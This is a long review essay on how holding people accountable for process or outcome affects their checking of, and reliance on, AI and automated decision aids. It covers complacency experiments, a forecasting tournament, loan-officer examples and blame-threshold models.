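| Experiment | Material or task | What the researchers varied besides accountability |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Social media posts | Nothing |
| 1B | A report on customer feedback | Nothing |
| 2 | Promotional emails | Nothing |
| 3 | A customer's refund request | How complex the task was and how heavy the workload was |
| 4 | Scheduling appointments | Whether the work depended on colleagues |
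| 5 | A warranty claim | Whether people answered for the outcome or the process |

Le and Kunz report that low accountability led participants to approve AI output that contained errors. They attribute this to "AI complacency", which they define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output. They distinguish it from over-reliance, which they define as deferring to a system because one believes it knows better. A similar distinction, between not looking at the gauges and trusting the aid over them, arose in the student experiment from 2000. Le and Kunz designed their third experiment (called Study 2) partly to rule out over-reliance as the explanation.

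This is the closest recent equivalent of the 1990s result. The researchers assigned accountability and measured whether people let the AI's factual errors through. They ran several experiments on different materials, so the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one task.

But the high-accountability instruction combined a duty to verify, a review by a manager and a demand for justification, and any of these could have produced the effect. Skitka found that telling students they must verify the aid's directives made no significant difference, which gives some reason to attribute the effect to the manager's review rather than the duty. A third group that had to verify the posts but expected no review would test this directly. Comparing high accountability with low also doesn't show which of the two changed behaviour. Freeing people of responsibility for checking may make them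 careless, and adding a review to an ordinary job, where employees already feel somewhat responsible, may change little.

The outcome measures also favour suspicious people. Le and Kunz measured participants' approval of faulty output, their willingness to oversee AI output, and their tendency to trust it even when it was wrong. None of the main outcomes measured whether participants rejected correct material. An employee who sent every AI-written post back for correction would never approve a faulty one, but the agency would gain little from using the AI.

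In the marketing task, checking was easy because the client's brief contained the three facts that the posts had to get right. This made the task more like checking Skitka's gauges than like much real work with AI-written text. Accountability can make an employee more willing to check a long report, but the employee may still have no list of correct facts to compare it with and may not know which sentences need checking.

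In the refund and scheduling experiments, Le and Kunz found that low accountability had a stronger effect on complacency when tasks were complex and the workload was heavy. That makes sense if checking takes time and attention that people need for other things. They also found that complacent people became even less willing to oversee the AI's output when their work depended on colleagues. This fits Cummings's comparison with social loafing, except that here people may be leaving the checking to colleagues as well as to the machine. However, the researchers measured complacency rather than assigning it, so its apparent effects could partly reflect other differences between complacent people and the rest.

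### Losing money for wrong answers

An employer can also raise the stakes by penalising errors without asking anyone to explain them. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) told participants how large a bonus they could earn and reduced it for every incorrect answer. Participants received the AI's advice as a second opinion, and those under this pressure relied on it more appropriately.

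In the rule for when to check, a lost bonus raises L, the loss a person suffers from an uncaught error. The result therefore supports the idea that people become more discriminating when they lose more from errors. It does not replicate the accountability effect, because nobody had to give reasons or had an audience to impress. The bonus also gives people no reason to defer defensively, since they lose the same amount for following bad advice however good their excuse.

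Money may not be enough when the AI is persuasive or the questions are hard. NeuronFeed's *AI advice eliminates human willingness to say "I don't know," study finds* summarises an experiment in which participants could decline to answer questions. With AI advice available, they answered more of them, were correct only about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made them slightly more accurate and more willing to say that they didn't know, but still far less willing than people without the AI. This is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than Haduong and Smith's own report, but the two results are compatible, because penalties could improve people's use of advice and still leave them worse off than they would be without the advice.

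### Working where a partner can see the prompts

Accountability can also come from a colleague who watches the work as it happens. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), participants wrote code with an AI system and, in some conditions, a human partner. In one version, the partners could see each other's prompts and the AI's responses. Participants felt more responsible for how they used the AI when they had a partner, and the effect was strongest when the prompts were visible. One participant said she was more careful because her partner could see her prompts. Participants with a partner also put less AI-generated code into their final programs.

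However, two partners can solve problems together that one of them would have given to the AI, so they might use less AI-generated code even if neither felt observed. The visible prompts come closer to isolating the effect of accountability, but they also make it easier to discuss the AI's answers. In one pair that talked little, 56% of the final code still came from the AI. The researchers thought poor communication had weakened the accountability effect, but it may just have meant that the partners helped each other less.

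The amount of AI-generated code measures reliance, not error. A programmer who rejects correct code and writes a worse version by hand relies less on the AI but doesn't improve the program. To compare this experiment with those of the 1990s, we would need to know how many faults each group found in the AI's code and how much correct code it rejected.

### Explanations that move responsibility to the AI

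If people check less because they feel that a machine is responsible, the machine's design could undo the effect of an employer's instruction. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied this possibility with explanations, which many designers add to AI systems to help people spot bad advice. In an online experiment, 200 participants classified prices with the help of an AI system. Some also saw which features of a case had influenced the AI's recommendation.

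The researchers distinguished a "positive consultation", in which someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, from a "negative consultation", in which someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The two measures of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 are based on these switches.

Explanations had two opposing effects on negative consultations. They made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer wrong switches. But transparency was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more wrong switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations directly prevented six wrong switches in every 100 opportunities but caused four by increasing trust and making people feel less responsible. They would prevent two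 on balance, while a system that gave the same information but left people feeling responsible might prevent as many as six.

Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for positive consultations. So people who put more responsibility on the AI did not seem to make up for their wrong switches by following it more often when it was right.

The researchers assigned explanations but not responsibility, so the experiment did not test accountability. The link between holding the AI responsible and following its wrong advice is a correlation, like the one Skitka found between off-loading responsibility and making errors. Causation could run the other way, since someone who has just abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one has a motive to hold the AI responsible. The natural next experiment would give some people explanations, tell others to expect an interview, and do both for a third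 group. If expecting an interview cancelled the harmful effect of the explanations, that would be good evidence that the explanations did harm by making people feel less responsible.

Researchers have also proposed that working with an AI makes people feel more responsible. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague, then learned that customers had complained of discriminatory lending and that an internal audit had found their team responsible. The researchers expected people paired with the AI to attribute more of the responsibility to themselves.

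Both ideas could be right, because they concern different moments. During the work, a person may feel that the AI is handling the difficult part. After an audit finds a fault, the same person may realise that they have no colleague to share the blame. Responsibility can make people check only if they feel it before they decide, so an employer might have to prompt that realisation earlier, for example by describing a past audit before the work begins.

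### Tests without published results

Two other experiments would address gaps in this evidence, but neither seems to have published results. The first follows up *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments on automation bias and on "selective adherence", the tendency to adopt algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype. Their conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describes a plan to repeat an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants and randomly assign some of them to pre-decisional accountability. They hypothesized that accountability would weaken selective adherence, but the abstract contains no findings.

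The design helps distinguish closer thinking from general distrust of algorithms, which a simple count of how often people follow an algorithm would not do. Suppose people follow 70% of the advice that matches a stereotype and 50% of the advice that doesn't. If accountability only made them more suspicious of algorithms in general, both figures might fall by 15 points, leaving the 20-point gap unchanged. If it made them think harder about why they believed the advice, the gap should shrink, which would be hard to explain by distrust alone. A smaller gap would still be evidence about fairness rather than accuracy, unless the researchers also knew which advice was correct.

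The second is a trial of AI forecasting that Spurthy Dharanikota and Akhil Ilango of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore registered in March 2026. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), the trial's entry, lists it as ongoing until December 2027. Participants predict product demand, with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary what participants learn about the tool's development and reliability, and whether the participant or an outside analytics team is responsible for the tool's errors.

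The main outcome is the weight that people put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast).

Somebody who first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The weight alone doesn't show whether someone used the advice well, since moving halfway towards a terrible forecast also gives 0.5. But the researchers will also measure the error in the final forecasts, so they should be able to tell whether people who put less weight on the advice predict better.

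The researchers plan to recruit about 400 people, with around 80 in each of five groups, one of which gets no AI advice. Comparing all the participants who are responsible for the tool's errors with all those who are not would put about 160 on each side, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations. That is much smaller than the experiment with 93 recruiters could reliably detect. The researchers describe their plan as registered before data collection, but the entry gives 10 January 2026 as the start of the intervention, 11 weeks before the registration date. They need to explain this discrepancy when they report the results.

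The first experiment will not be a direct replication either, because being responsible for a tool's errors differs from having to justify one's decisions. A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will separate three parts of accountability: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Most earlier researchers combined monitoring with the threat of blame or criticism. If monitoring alone changed how people used the forecasts, an organisation might get much of the benefit by reviewing decisions regularly, without threatening to punish anyone for the AI's mistakes.

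## Accountability for the process compared with accountability for the outcome

Dharanikota and Ilango vary who answers for an AI tool's errors, but an organisation must also decide what people answer for. A bank can ask a loan officer how she reached her decisions (process accountability) or whether the borrowers repaid (outcome accountability). From the 1990s, most researchers who compared the two concluded that process accountability led to better judgment. Later, forecasters in a ten-month experiment did better under outcome accountability, and other researchers failed to replicate one of the best-known earlier results. The choice is even harder when people use a decision aid, because the approved process may be to follow the aid.

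### Experiments that favoured process accountability

In one of these experiments, Simonson and Staw (1992, *Deescalation Strategies*) compared ways of getting people who had backed a losing project to respond to the evidence against it. People who had to answer for their decision process committed less to the project, while people who had to answer for the outcome tended to commit more. Making a bad outcome less threatening also reduced commitment, so people probably kept investing partly because they were afraid of having failed.

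Suppose a manager has spent $100,000 on a product that isn't selling, and another $50,000 would give it a 20% chance of earning $150,000. The expected return on that $50,000 is only $30,000, so she should stop. But if her superiors will ask only whether the product succeeded, stopping guarantees that she fails, while continuing gives her a 20% chance of success. If they will ask how she decided, she can justify stopping by showing them the calculation.

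In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported experiments in which people judged the attitudes of others. Process accountability made people's confidence more realistic. Outcome accountability made their judgments vary more for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which gives him a reason to try harder but doesn't tell him how to hit.

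Noise does damage even when it cancels out on average. The Brier score, a common measure of error in probability forecasts, shows how much. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = 2 × (probability given − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.42. Another who wavers between 50% and 90% for no good reason will average 0.50, although her average forecast is also 70%.

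However, the process-accountable participants used irrelevant information more often. This resembles the dilution effect, in which accountable students read too much into useless facts about a stranger. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, likewise warns that information overload can make decision makers concentrate on unimportant details. He and his co-authors used eye-tracking to study how people chose projects to fund. People with a process focus still made better decisions than those with an outcome focus, and picked the best project more often.

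### When the advantage disappears

In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) challenged the view that process accountability is always better. In three studies, participants made judgments from several cues, or pieces of information that help to predict something. In elemental tasks, each cue adds to or subtracts from the answer independently. For example, a lender might score an applicant's income and savings separately and add the points together. In configural tasks, the cues interact, so a high income might count for a lot if the job is permanent but for very little if it ends next month.

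Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues attribute this to how people make such judgments. People can work out how much each cue matters and add up the results, or they can compare the new case with similar cases they remember. Process accountability improved the first method, which works only when the cues add up, and left the second unchanged. The effect also depended on people's analytical intelligence and on how much they preferred to think things through.

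Comparing process accountability with outcome accountability can't show on its own whether process accountability helps or outcome accountability hurts. The later experiments described above, in which people justified numerical judgments on randomly chosen trials, compared justification with no justification and found no difference in accuracy, even on an elemental task. Both sets of results could be right if outcome accountability makes people's judgments worse and process accountability does little. In that case, an organisation that currently holds its staff accountable for neither would gain little by asking them to explain their methods.

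The result on losing projects has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as failed. They kept their first experiment as close to the original as they could and found no effect. In a second experiment, with a stronger accountability instruction and more participants, neither kind of accountability made a difference.

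Two of the same researchers got a similar result for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. An experiment published in 2009 had suggested that accountability reduces it. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, tested which kind of accountability was responsible and found no effect of either kind in two experiments. These failures concern two biases, so they don't refute the work on judging from several cues, but they make it risky to treat it as settled that process accountability is better.

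The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, written from the standpoint of a management system designer, examines process and outcome accountability in several kinds of task. In one, people learn to predict from several cues. In another, they solve problems that require sudden insight, and in a third, they make choices in two environments. In the "compensatory" environment, several good features can make up for a bad one, while in the "noncompensatory" environment a single cue can outweigh all the others.

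If process accountability makes people use more information, it should help when every cue deserves some weight and waste time when one cue settles the question. Skitka's simulated flight was close to the second case, because one glance at the right gauge showed whether the aid was wrong. A loan application is usually closer to the first, since savings can make up for a modest income. An instruction that works well in one of these tasks may therefore do little in the other.

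### A ten-month test with forecasters

Tetlock and Mellers argued that intelligence agencies should test changes to accountability in controlled field trials before relying on them. One such trial ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. It had 1,850 participants and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Participants gave probabilities, could write justifications, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

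All the forecasters in the main experiment first took a 90-minute course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three standards. Outcome-accountable forecasters answered only for their accuracy. Process-accountable forecasters answered for the quality of their method, and learned that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. A "hybrid" group answered equally for accuracy and method. Half of the process score came from four measures of activity that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their justifications. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the justifications were and how well they applied the course.

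The researchers scored each group's average forecast. They also showed the justifications to the outside raters and counted how often the raters then changed their own forecasts.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led a rater to update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was significantly more accurate than the process group. The difference was roughly that between always giving 63% to whatever ended up happening, which would score about 0.28, and always giving it 59%, which would score about 0.33. The gap grew over the season and over the life of each question. It was smaller among individual forecasters. The two groups did about equally well on questions that appeared early, and the outcome group moved ahead only on later ones.

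Process accountability was better than outcome accountability for sharing knowledge. Raters updated their forecasts about 106 times per 1,000 readings of justifications from the process group, compared with about 82 times for the outcome group. Roughly 85% of updates in every group made the rater's forecast more accurate, so the process group's justifications produced about 20 more helpful updates per 1,000 readings and about four more harmful ones. These justifications were more persuasive, but the updates they produced improved accuracy no more than those from the other groups.

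Forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate under all three standards, so bad guidelines probably don't explain the process group's weaker results. The process group may have put effort into writing good explanations that it could have put into forecasting. Tetlock and Mellers had mentioned the danger that analysts would focus on convincing superiors of their rigour instead of on understanding the world. The researchers' own explanation is that people who answer for method stick to standard practice, while people who answer for results are free to experiment. That may not apply to every workplace, because two surveys of employees and a laboratory experiment with 211 people linked process accountability to more exploration of new ways of working.

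The groups also received different feedback. Outcome-accountable forecasters got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened but got no detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The outcome group may have improved because it could see its mistakes more clearly, which would fit the growing gap between the groups. Organisations that judge people by results usually tell them their results, so this combination is realistic. But the tournament doesn't show that outcome accountability would help people who seldom learn whether they were right.

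The same problem affects the tournament's evidence that accountability helps at all. A group that was not accountable scored 0.41, far worse than the outcome group's 0.28. But the unaccountable group also received no feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that its members were not well matched with the others.

Most of the experiments that favoured process accountability lasted a single session and used tasks with known right answers. In those conditions a good method leads fairly reliably to good results, and people who answer only for results have little time to discover what works. Someone who has used a decision aid for years has had time to learn, as the forecasters had. But she may have had much less feedback than they did, because if she follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, she may never find out that it was wrong.

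### Two meanings of "process"

In the forecasting tournament and most of the laboratory experiments, a good process meant thinking carefully about the evidence. When a person has an aid, an employer who asks for a good process may want her to show either that she checked the aid against other information before acting, or that she followed the approved procedure, which may be to do what the aid recommends.

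The second kind of process can be sensible. If an aid has a better record than the people who use it, and they can't tell when it is wrong, an organisation may get the best results by having them follow it. The students in Skitka's first experiment responded correctly more often with the aid than without it, despite the errors it caused. But a person who is accountable for following the procedure has no reason to look for cases where it gives the wrong answer.

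Employees can interpret the same instruction in different ways. If told to "be prepared to explain how you used the system", one might compare its output with the file, while another might make sure she can say she used it. The way managers ask also matters. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* criticises the experimental literature for overlooking what accountability systems signal about working relationships. An employee who takes a demand for justification as a sign of distrust may look for the answer that is hardest to criticise, which may well be "I followed the recommendation".

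The first kind of process can also turn into the second. According to Tetlock and Mellers, supporters of outcome accountability worry that demands for rigour become bureaucratic rituals designed to satisfy critics. A bank might begin by asking loan officers what they learned from an applicant's bank statements, and a few years later hold them accountable only for ticking a box to confirm that they had read the statements.

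The researchers who ran the tournament suggest that process accountability may work best where standard practice reliably produces good results. They add that algorithms tend to outperform people in such settings, and that the more concisely an organisation can write down its process, the more easily it can hand the work to an algorithm. This is a problem for people who supervise an automated aid, because the cases that need their judgment are often the ones for which nobody has managed to write a good procedure.

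### A loan officer under three standards

In an example with invented numbers, a loan officer uses a scoring tool that recommends approving or refusing each application. The tool recommends approving 70 of 100 applicants, 8 of whom would default, and refusing the other 30, 12 of whom would repay. It is therefore wrong in 20 cases. The officer can check a recommendation by reading the applicant's bank statements, which reveals half of the tool's mistakes and never makes a correct recommendation look wrong.

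If the officer has to show that she followed the procedure, and the procedure is to use the score, she will accept every recommendation. This standard discourages under-reliance, since she would have to defend any decision to reject the tool's advice. It does nothing to discourage commission errors, and she makes all 20 while fully complying with the procedure. Banks can unintentionally create the same effect by demanding reasons only when an officer overrides the tool.

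If she has to show that she checked, she will read the statements in every case and find half of the tool's mistakes. She will make 4 bad loans and refuse 6 good applicants. This standard discourages commission errors on both approvals and refusals, provided that someone checks what she found, not only whether she opened the file.

Under an outcome standard, the bank counts defaults. The officer has a good reason to check the 70 recommended approvals, and by doing so she catches 4 of the 8 bad ones. She has no reason to check the 30 recommended refusals, because nobody will ever find out that 12 of those people would have repaid. She also has a reason to turn down anyone who makes her uneasy. Suppose she refuses 10 more applicants whom the tool recommended, of whom 2 would have defaulted and 8 would have repaid. The results under the three standards are:

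| The officer must | Loans made | Defaults | Good applicants refused | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that she followed the procedure | 70 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Show that she checked | 72 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Answer for defaults | 56 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The outcome standard produces the lowest default rate but the most mistakes. Its default rate is 3.6%, compared with 5.6% for the officer who checks everything and 11.4% for the one who follows the tool. It discourages commission errors only when they end in a default, and it encourages under-reliance whenever the tool recommends approval.

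If a default costs the bank more than seven times as much as losing a good customer, the cautious officer does better for the bank than the one who checks everything, though presumably not for the 20 people she wrongly refused. The bank could learn about such refusals by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally turn down, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.

The standards also differ on omission errors. Suppose the tool flags applications that look fraudulent but misses one with a forged payslip. An officer who answers for following the procedure has done nothing wrong by approving it. An officer who answers for defaults has some reason to look at the payslip, since the loan will probably go bad. An officer who has to show that she checked will look at it only if she is also required to check applications the tool did not flag. Many checking rules require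 a check only after an alert, so they would miss this kind of error.

People can also manipulate outcome standards. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth, which hurt the firm. They also imagine managers of analysts inflating their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions to the ones they answer for. A loan officer could similarly steer difficult applicants to a colleague.

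A hybrid standard, which judges both process and outcome, might limit these problems. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of financial firms that reward employees for profits but limit the risks they may take, so an employee who makes a lot of money by exceeding those limits can still lose her job. The loan officer's bank could count the defaults on her loans and also check a sample of her refusals to see whether she had read the statements. In the tournament, individual forecasters held to a hybrid standard were about as accurate as those accountable for outcomes, and their justifications were nearly as persuasive as those of the process group. But the hybrid forecasters knew that accuracy and method counted equally. A loan officer who didn't know how her bank weighed the two might focus on whichever one her manager mentioned last.

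### Which standard did the 1990s experiments use?

The students in the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had to answer for their accuracy, speed or overall performance, all of which are closer to outcome standards than to process standards. Mosier and colleagues report no benefit from answering for speed, but the students who answered for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more and made fewer errors. That improvement is unexpected given the 1990s research on outcome accountability.

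Features of the simulated flight may explain this. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had objected that people held accountable for outcomes are told to do well but not how. Skitka's students, however, knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so they had an obvious way to be accurate. Their results also depended little on luck, and the scoring covered both the events the aid failed to announce and its false directives, whereas the loan officer's bank can't see the good applicants she refuses.

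The students may also have expected someone to ask about their methods, in which case the condition combined accountability for the process with accountability for the outcome. The label "accountable for accuracy" describes only what the researchers wanted the students to care about, not what the students expected to have to explain.

The pilots faced something closer to a process standard, because they expected an interview in which they would justify their strategies for using the automation, though they also had to justify their performance. This accountability had no significant effect, and one possible reason is that "process" is ambiguous. If some pilots prepared for the interview by checking the automation and others by making full use of it, the instruction might have affected everyone without changing the average.

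We can't conclude from these two experiments that outcome accountability reduces automation bias and process accountability doesn't. The experiments differed in their participants, equipment and tasks as well as in what people answered for, and with so few pilots, a useful effect could easily have been missed. Neither experiment compared the two standards. The researchers who ran the forecasting tournament cite a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising than process accountability did. That description fits neither experiment, because none of the students was held to a process standard and all the accountable pilots expected the same interview.

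### Comparing the two standards with AI advice

A direct test would give people an aid that is sometimes wrong, randomly assign them to answer for either their process or the outcome, and count how often they follow its right and wrong recommendations. No published experiment seems to have done all of this.

The warranty-claim experiment by Le and Kunz comes closest to testing which kind of accountability makes people better at telling right AI output from wrong. It varied whether people working with AI output answered for the outcome or the process, but none of its main measures recorded whether they rejected correct output, so it can't show which kind works better.

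Other experiments cover part of the question. Van Rinsum and his co-authors compared a process focus with an outcome focus and gave people a diagram of how one result leads to another. The diagram helped people to organise information but did not recommend a project, so they could not make a mistake by following its advice, as they can with an alert or a score. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla compare advice from a person with advice from an algorithm, both for operating decisions and for reporting decisions, which carry more accountability. They tell some participants that the adviser has a high but imperfect accuracy rate. They reason that accountable people think more critically and will therefore notice an algorithm's imperfections more. Their design varies the degree of accountability but does not compare accountability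 for the process with accountability for the outcome.

A better experiment would need two process groups, one that had to show it had checked the aid and one that had to show it had followed a procedure based on the aid. Combining them could produce a misleading average, as it may have done with the pilots. If the argument about the loan officer is right, the first group should become better at telling right advice from wrong, and the second should follow more of both. An outcome group should improve only if it learns how its decisions turned out, so half of its members would receive that feedback. The experiment would also need several sessions, because in the forecasting tournament the individuals who answered for outcomes did no better than the others on the early questions.

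## How the expected audience pushes people towards or away from an aid

People who have to answer for their decisions try to guess which mistakes their audience will forgive, whatever standard their organisation sets. A junior doctor may work for a consultant who thinks that diagnostic software catches what tired people miss, or for one who thinks that juniors rely on it instead of thinking. She would have more explaining to do to the first consultant if she ignored the software, and to the second if she followed it, even with the same patient and the same recommendation. Accountability can therefore make people use an aid more or less without making them any better at telling when it is right.

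### How expected blame changes the decision

Suppose the doctor must either follow or override a recommendation to operate, and only one of these choices is right. Let p be her own estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right. Let F be the blame she expects if she follows it and it proves wrong, and V the blame she expects if she overrides it and it proves right. Her expected blame is (1 − p) × F if she follows and p × V if she overrides, so she minimises it by following when

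p > F ÷ (F + V).

| How her audience blames errors | F | V | She follows when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three times as much after overriding | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Three times as much after following | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the second row, she follows a recommendation that she thinks is only 30% likely to be right, because 30% is above her threshold. This is defensive deference. In the third row, she rejects a recommendation that she thinks is 70% likely to be right, which is just as defensive.

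Only the ratio of F to V affects the threshold, so a hospital that doubled the blame for every error would give its doctors more reason to check, but they would still follow advice at the same level of confidence. Doctors can also defer defensively without a superior who punishes overrides. If the consultant treats the software as half an excuse, F falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

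Unequal blame also changes how useful checking is. Suppose the doctor is 90% confident in the recommendation, and a scan that contradicted it would reduce her confidence to 40%. With equal blame she would override it, so the scan might save her from a mistake. But if her audience blames her three times as much for wrongly overriding the aid as for wrongly following it, she will follow the recommendation whatever the scan shows, and has no reason to order it. An audience that strongly favours an aid can therefore discourage checking even among people who feel very accountable.

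The formula assumes the doctor cares only about blame, but most doctors also care about the patient. If either error causes her 4 units of distress about harming the patient, on top of blame of 1 for wrongly following the aid and 3 for wrongly overriding it, her threshold becomes 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. She still defers too much, but much less than a doctor who thinks only about the consultant.

### A model in which advice makes errors more costly

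*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this problem formally. In its main example, an algorithm recommends whether a judge should jail or release a defendant before trial. The judge can make an error by jailing someone harmless or by releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. Either error does harm, and the judge suffers an extra, personal penalty if she made it by going against the recommendation.

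The model gives the same threshold as the formula above. When the algorithm recommends jail, F is the loss from jailing someone harmless, and V is the loss from a bad release plus the extra loss from having ignored the algorithm. The extra loss makes the judge follow the recommendation more often, which wastes any information she has that the algorithm lacks.

A simple case that McLaughlin and Spiess use can show how large this waste might be. The judge and the algorithm each see a different score between 0 and 1, and every score is equally likely. The defendant will offend if the two scores add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its own score is above one half, and the judge sees only the recommendation and her own score. If the two ordinary errors are equally costly, their formulas give these results:

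| The judge's situation | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 25.0 |
| Algorithm, with no extra cost for ignoring it | 12.5 |
| Extra cost, twice that of an ordinary error, for a bad release against advice | 14.1 |
| Unlimited extra cost for a bad release against advice | 18.8 |
| Unlimited extra cost for any error against advice | 25.0 |

Moderate extra blame does little harm here, although it lowers the judge's threshold for jailing someone on the algorithm's recommendation from 50% to 25%. In the last row, she never overrides the algorithm, so together they do no better than either would alone. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in other settings a judge with a recommendation can do worse than one without. They suggest sometimes withholding the recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, which leaves the judge free to use her own information.

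They give several reasons to expect the extra penalty in practice. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice, which is easier if she followed the standard recommendation. A hiring manager can more easily explain hiring a disappointing employee if every assessment was favourable. The penalty may also be greater for some errors than for others, because some never come to light. For example, if a judge jails someone who would have behaved well if released, nobody finds out.

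Hidden errors can make a cautious judge look deferential to an algorithm. Suppose people discover every bad release but only one in ten unnecessary jailings, and blame the judge equally for each error they discover. When the algorithm recommends jail, F is 0.1 and V is 1, so she follows it if she thinks there is more than a 9% chance that it is right. When it recommends release, the values swap, and she follows it only if she is more than 91% confident. A researcher who looked only at recommendations to jail would therefore conclude that she deferred to the algorithm, even though she would appear to distrust it when it recommended release.

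The model is theoretical, and it adds a penalty only for errors people make by going against advice. It can therefore explain why people follow an aid too much, but not why they abandon one. To explain that as well, we would need to add a penalty for errors people make by following advice, such as the contempt of a consultant who thinks a competent doctor should have known better.

McLaughlin and Spiess also show that an error made by departing from a recommendation can feel worse even without an audience. People generally dislike losses more than they like equal gains. If a judge treats the recommended choice as her starting point, an error that leaves her worse off than if she had followed it will feel especially bad. To show that an audience causes deference, an experimenter therefore has to compare people who have one with people who don't.

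### When pressure to justify led people away from a good aid

Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, made this comparison with a task in which people predicted companies' bond ratings. They chose from four possible ratings, using three financial measures. Some also had the output of a mechanical model, a fixed formula that combined the measures.

Pressure improved people's unaided judgment but interfered with their use of a helpful model. Without the model, participants under no pressure averaged 4.64 correct ratings, those who had to justify their ratings in writing averaged 5.31, and those who competed for a cash prize averaged 5.58. Participants with the model relied on it when they faced no pressure, but relied on it less when they had to justify their ratings. The prospect of a prize also made them less accurate.

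In 1992 Ashton reported a more encouraging result from a similar task: requiring auditors to justify their judgments and giving them a model each improved their accuracy and consistency. Both findings can be true, because justification can raise average accuracy by helping people who work without a model, even if it makes people who have one use it less. To tell whether justification improves the use of an aid, we need separate results for the people who had the aid.

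The audience may explain why participants in Ashton's 1990 study turned away from the model. "I copied the formula's answer" is a poor written justification, and people may have expected more blame for copying a mistake than for making one through their own reasoning. That would make F greater than V in the blame formula.

However, people also depart from good rules when they have nobody to impress. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, students predicted which of 20 other students had won honours, and could use a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. The experimenters told them its accuracy and warned that it was hard to beat. Students whose pay did not depend on their answers got 66% right, while those who earned 10 cents a trial used the rule less and got 63% right. The second group seem to have tried too hard to beat the rule, much as accountable students in Tetlock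 and Boettger's experiment tried too hard to find meaning in useless facts. Ashton's participants may have done the same, especially since the prize also made their performance worse.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the person who would read their reasons trusted the model. If people had been avoiding the model to look thoughtful, these participants should rely on it more. If people had been trying too hard, the reader's opinion should make little difference.

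Penalties had a similar effect on auditors. In *The Effects of Decision Consequences on Auditors' Reliance on Decision Aids*, Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei (1997) had auditors assess the likelihood of fraud by a company's managers and choose an audit plan, with a computerised aid. When the researchers introduced penalties, the auditors tended to ignore the aid's recommendation. The blame formula would predict this if the auditors feared one outcome much more than another, for instance if they overrode advice to do less work because they feared missing a fraud. It would not predict this from penalties that fell equally on all errors, because those would not change the threshold.

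### Explaining only the overrides

An organisation can also push people towards an aid by choosing which decisions they must justify. In *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001) compared participants who had to justify no decisions, every decision, or only their disagreements with the aid.

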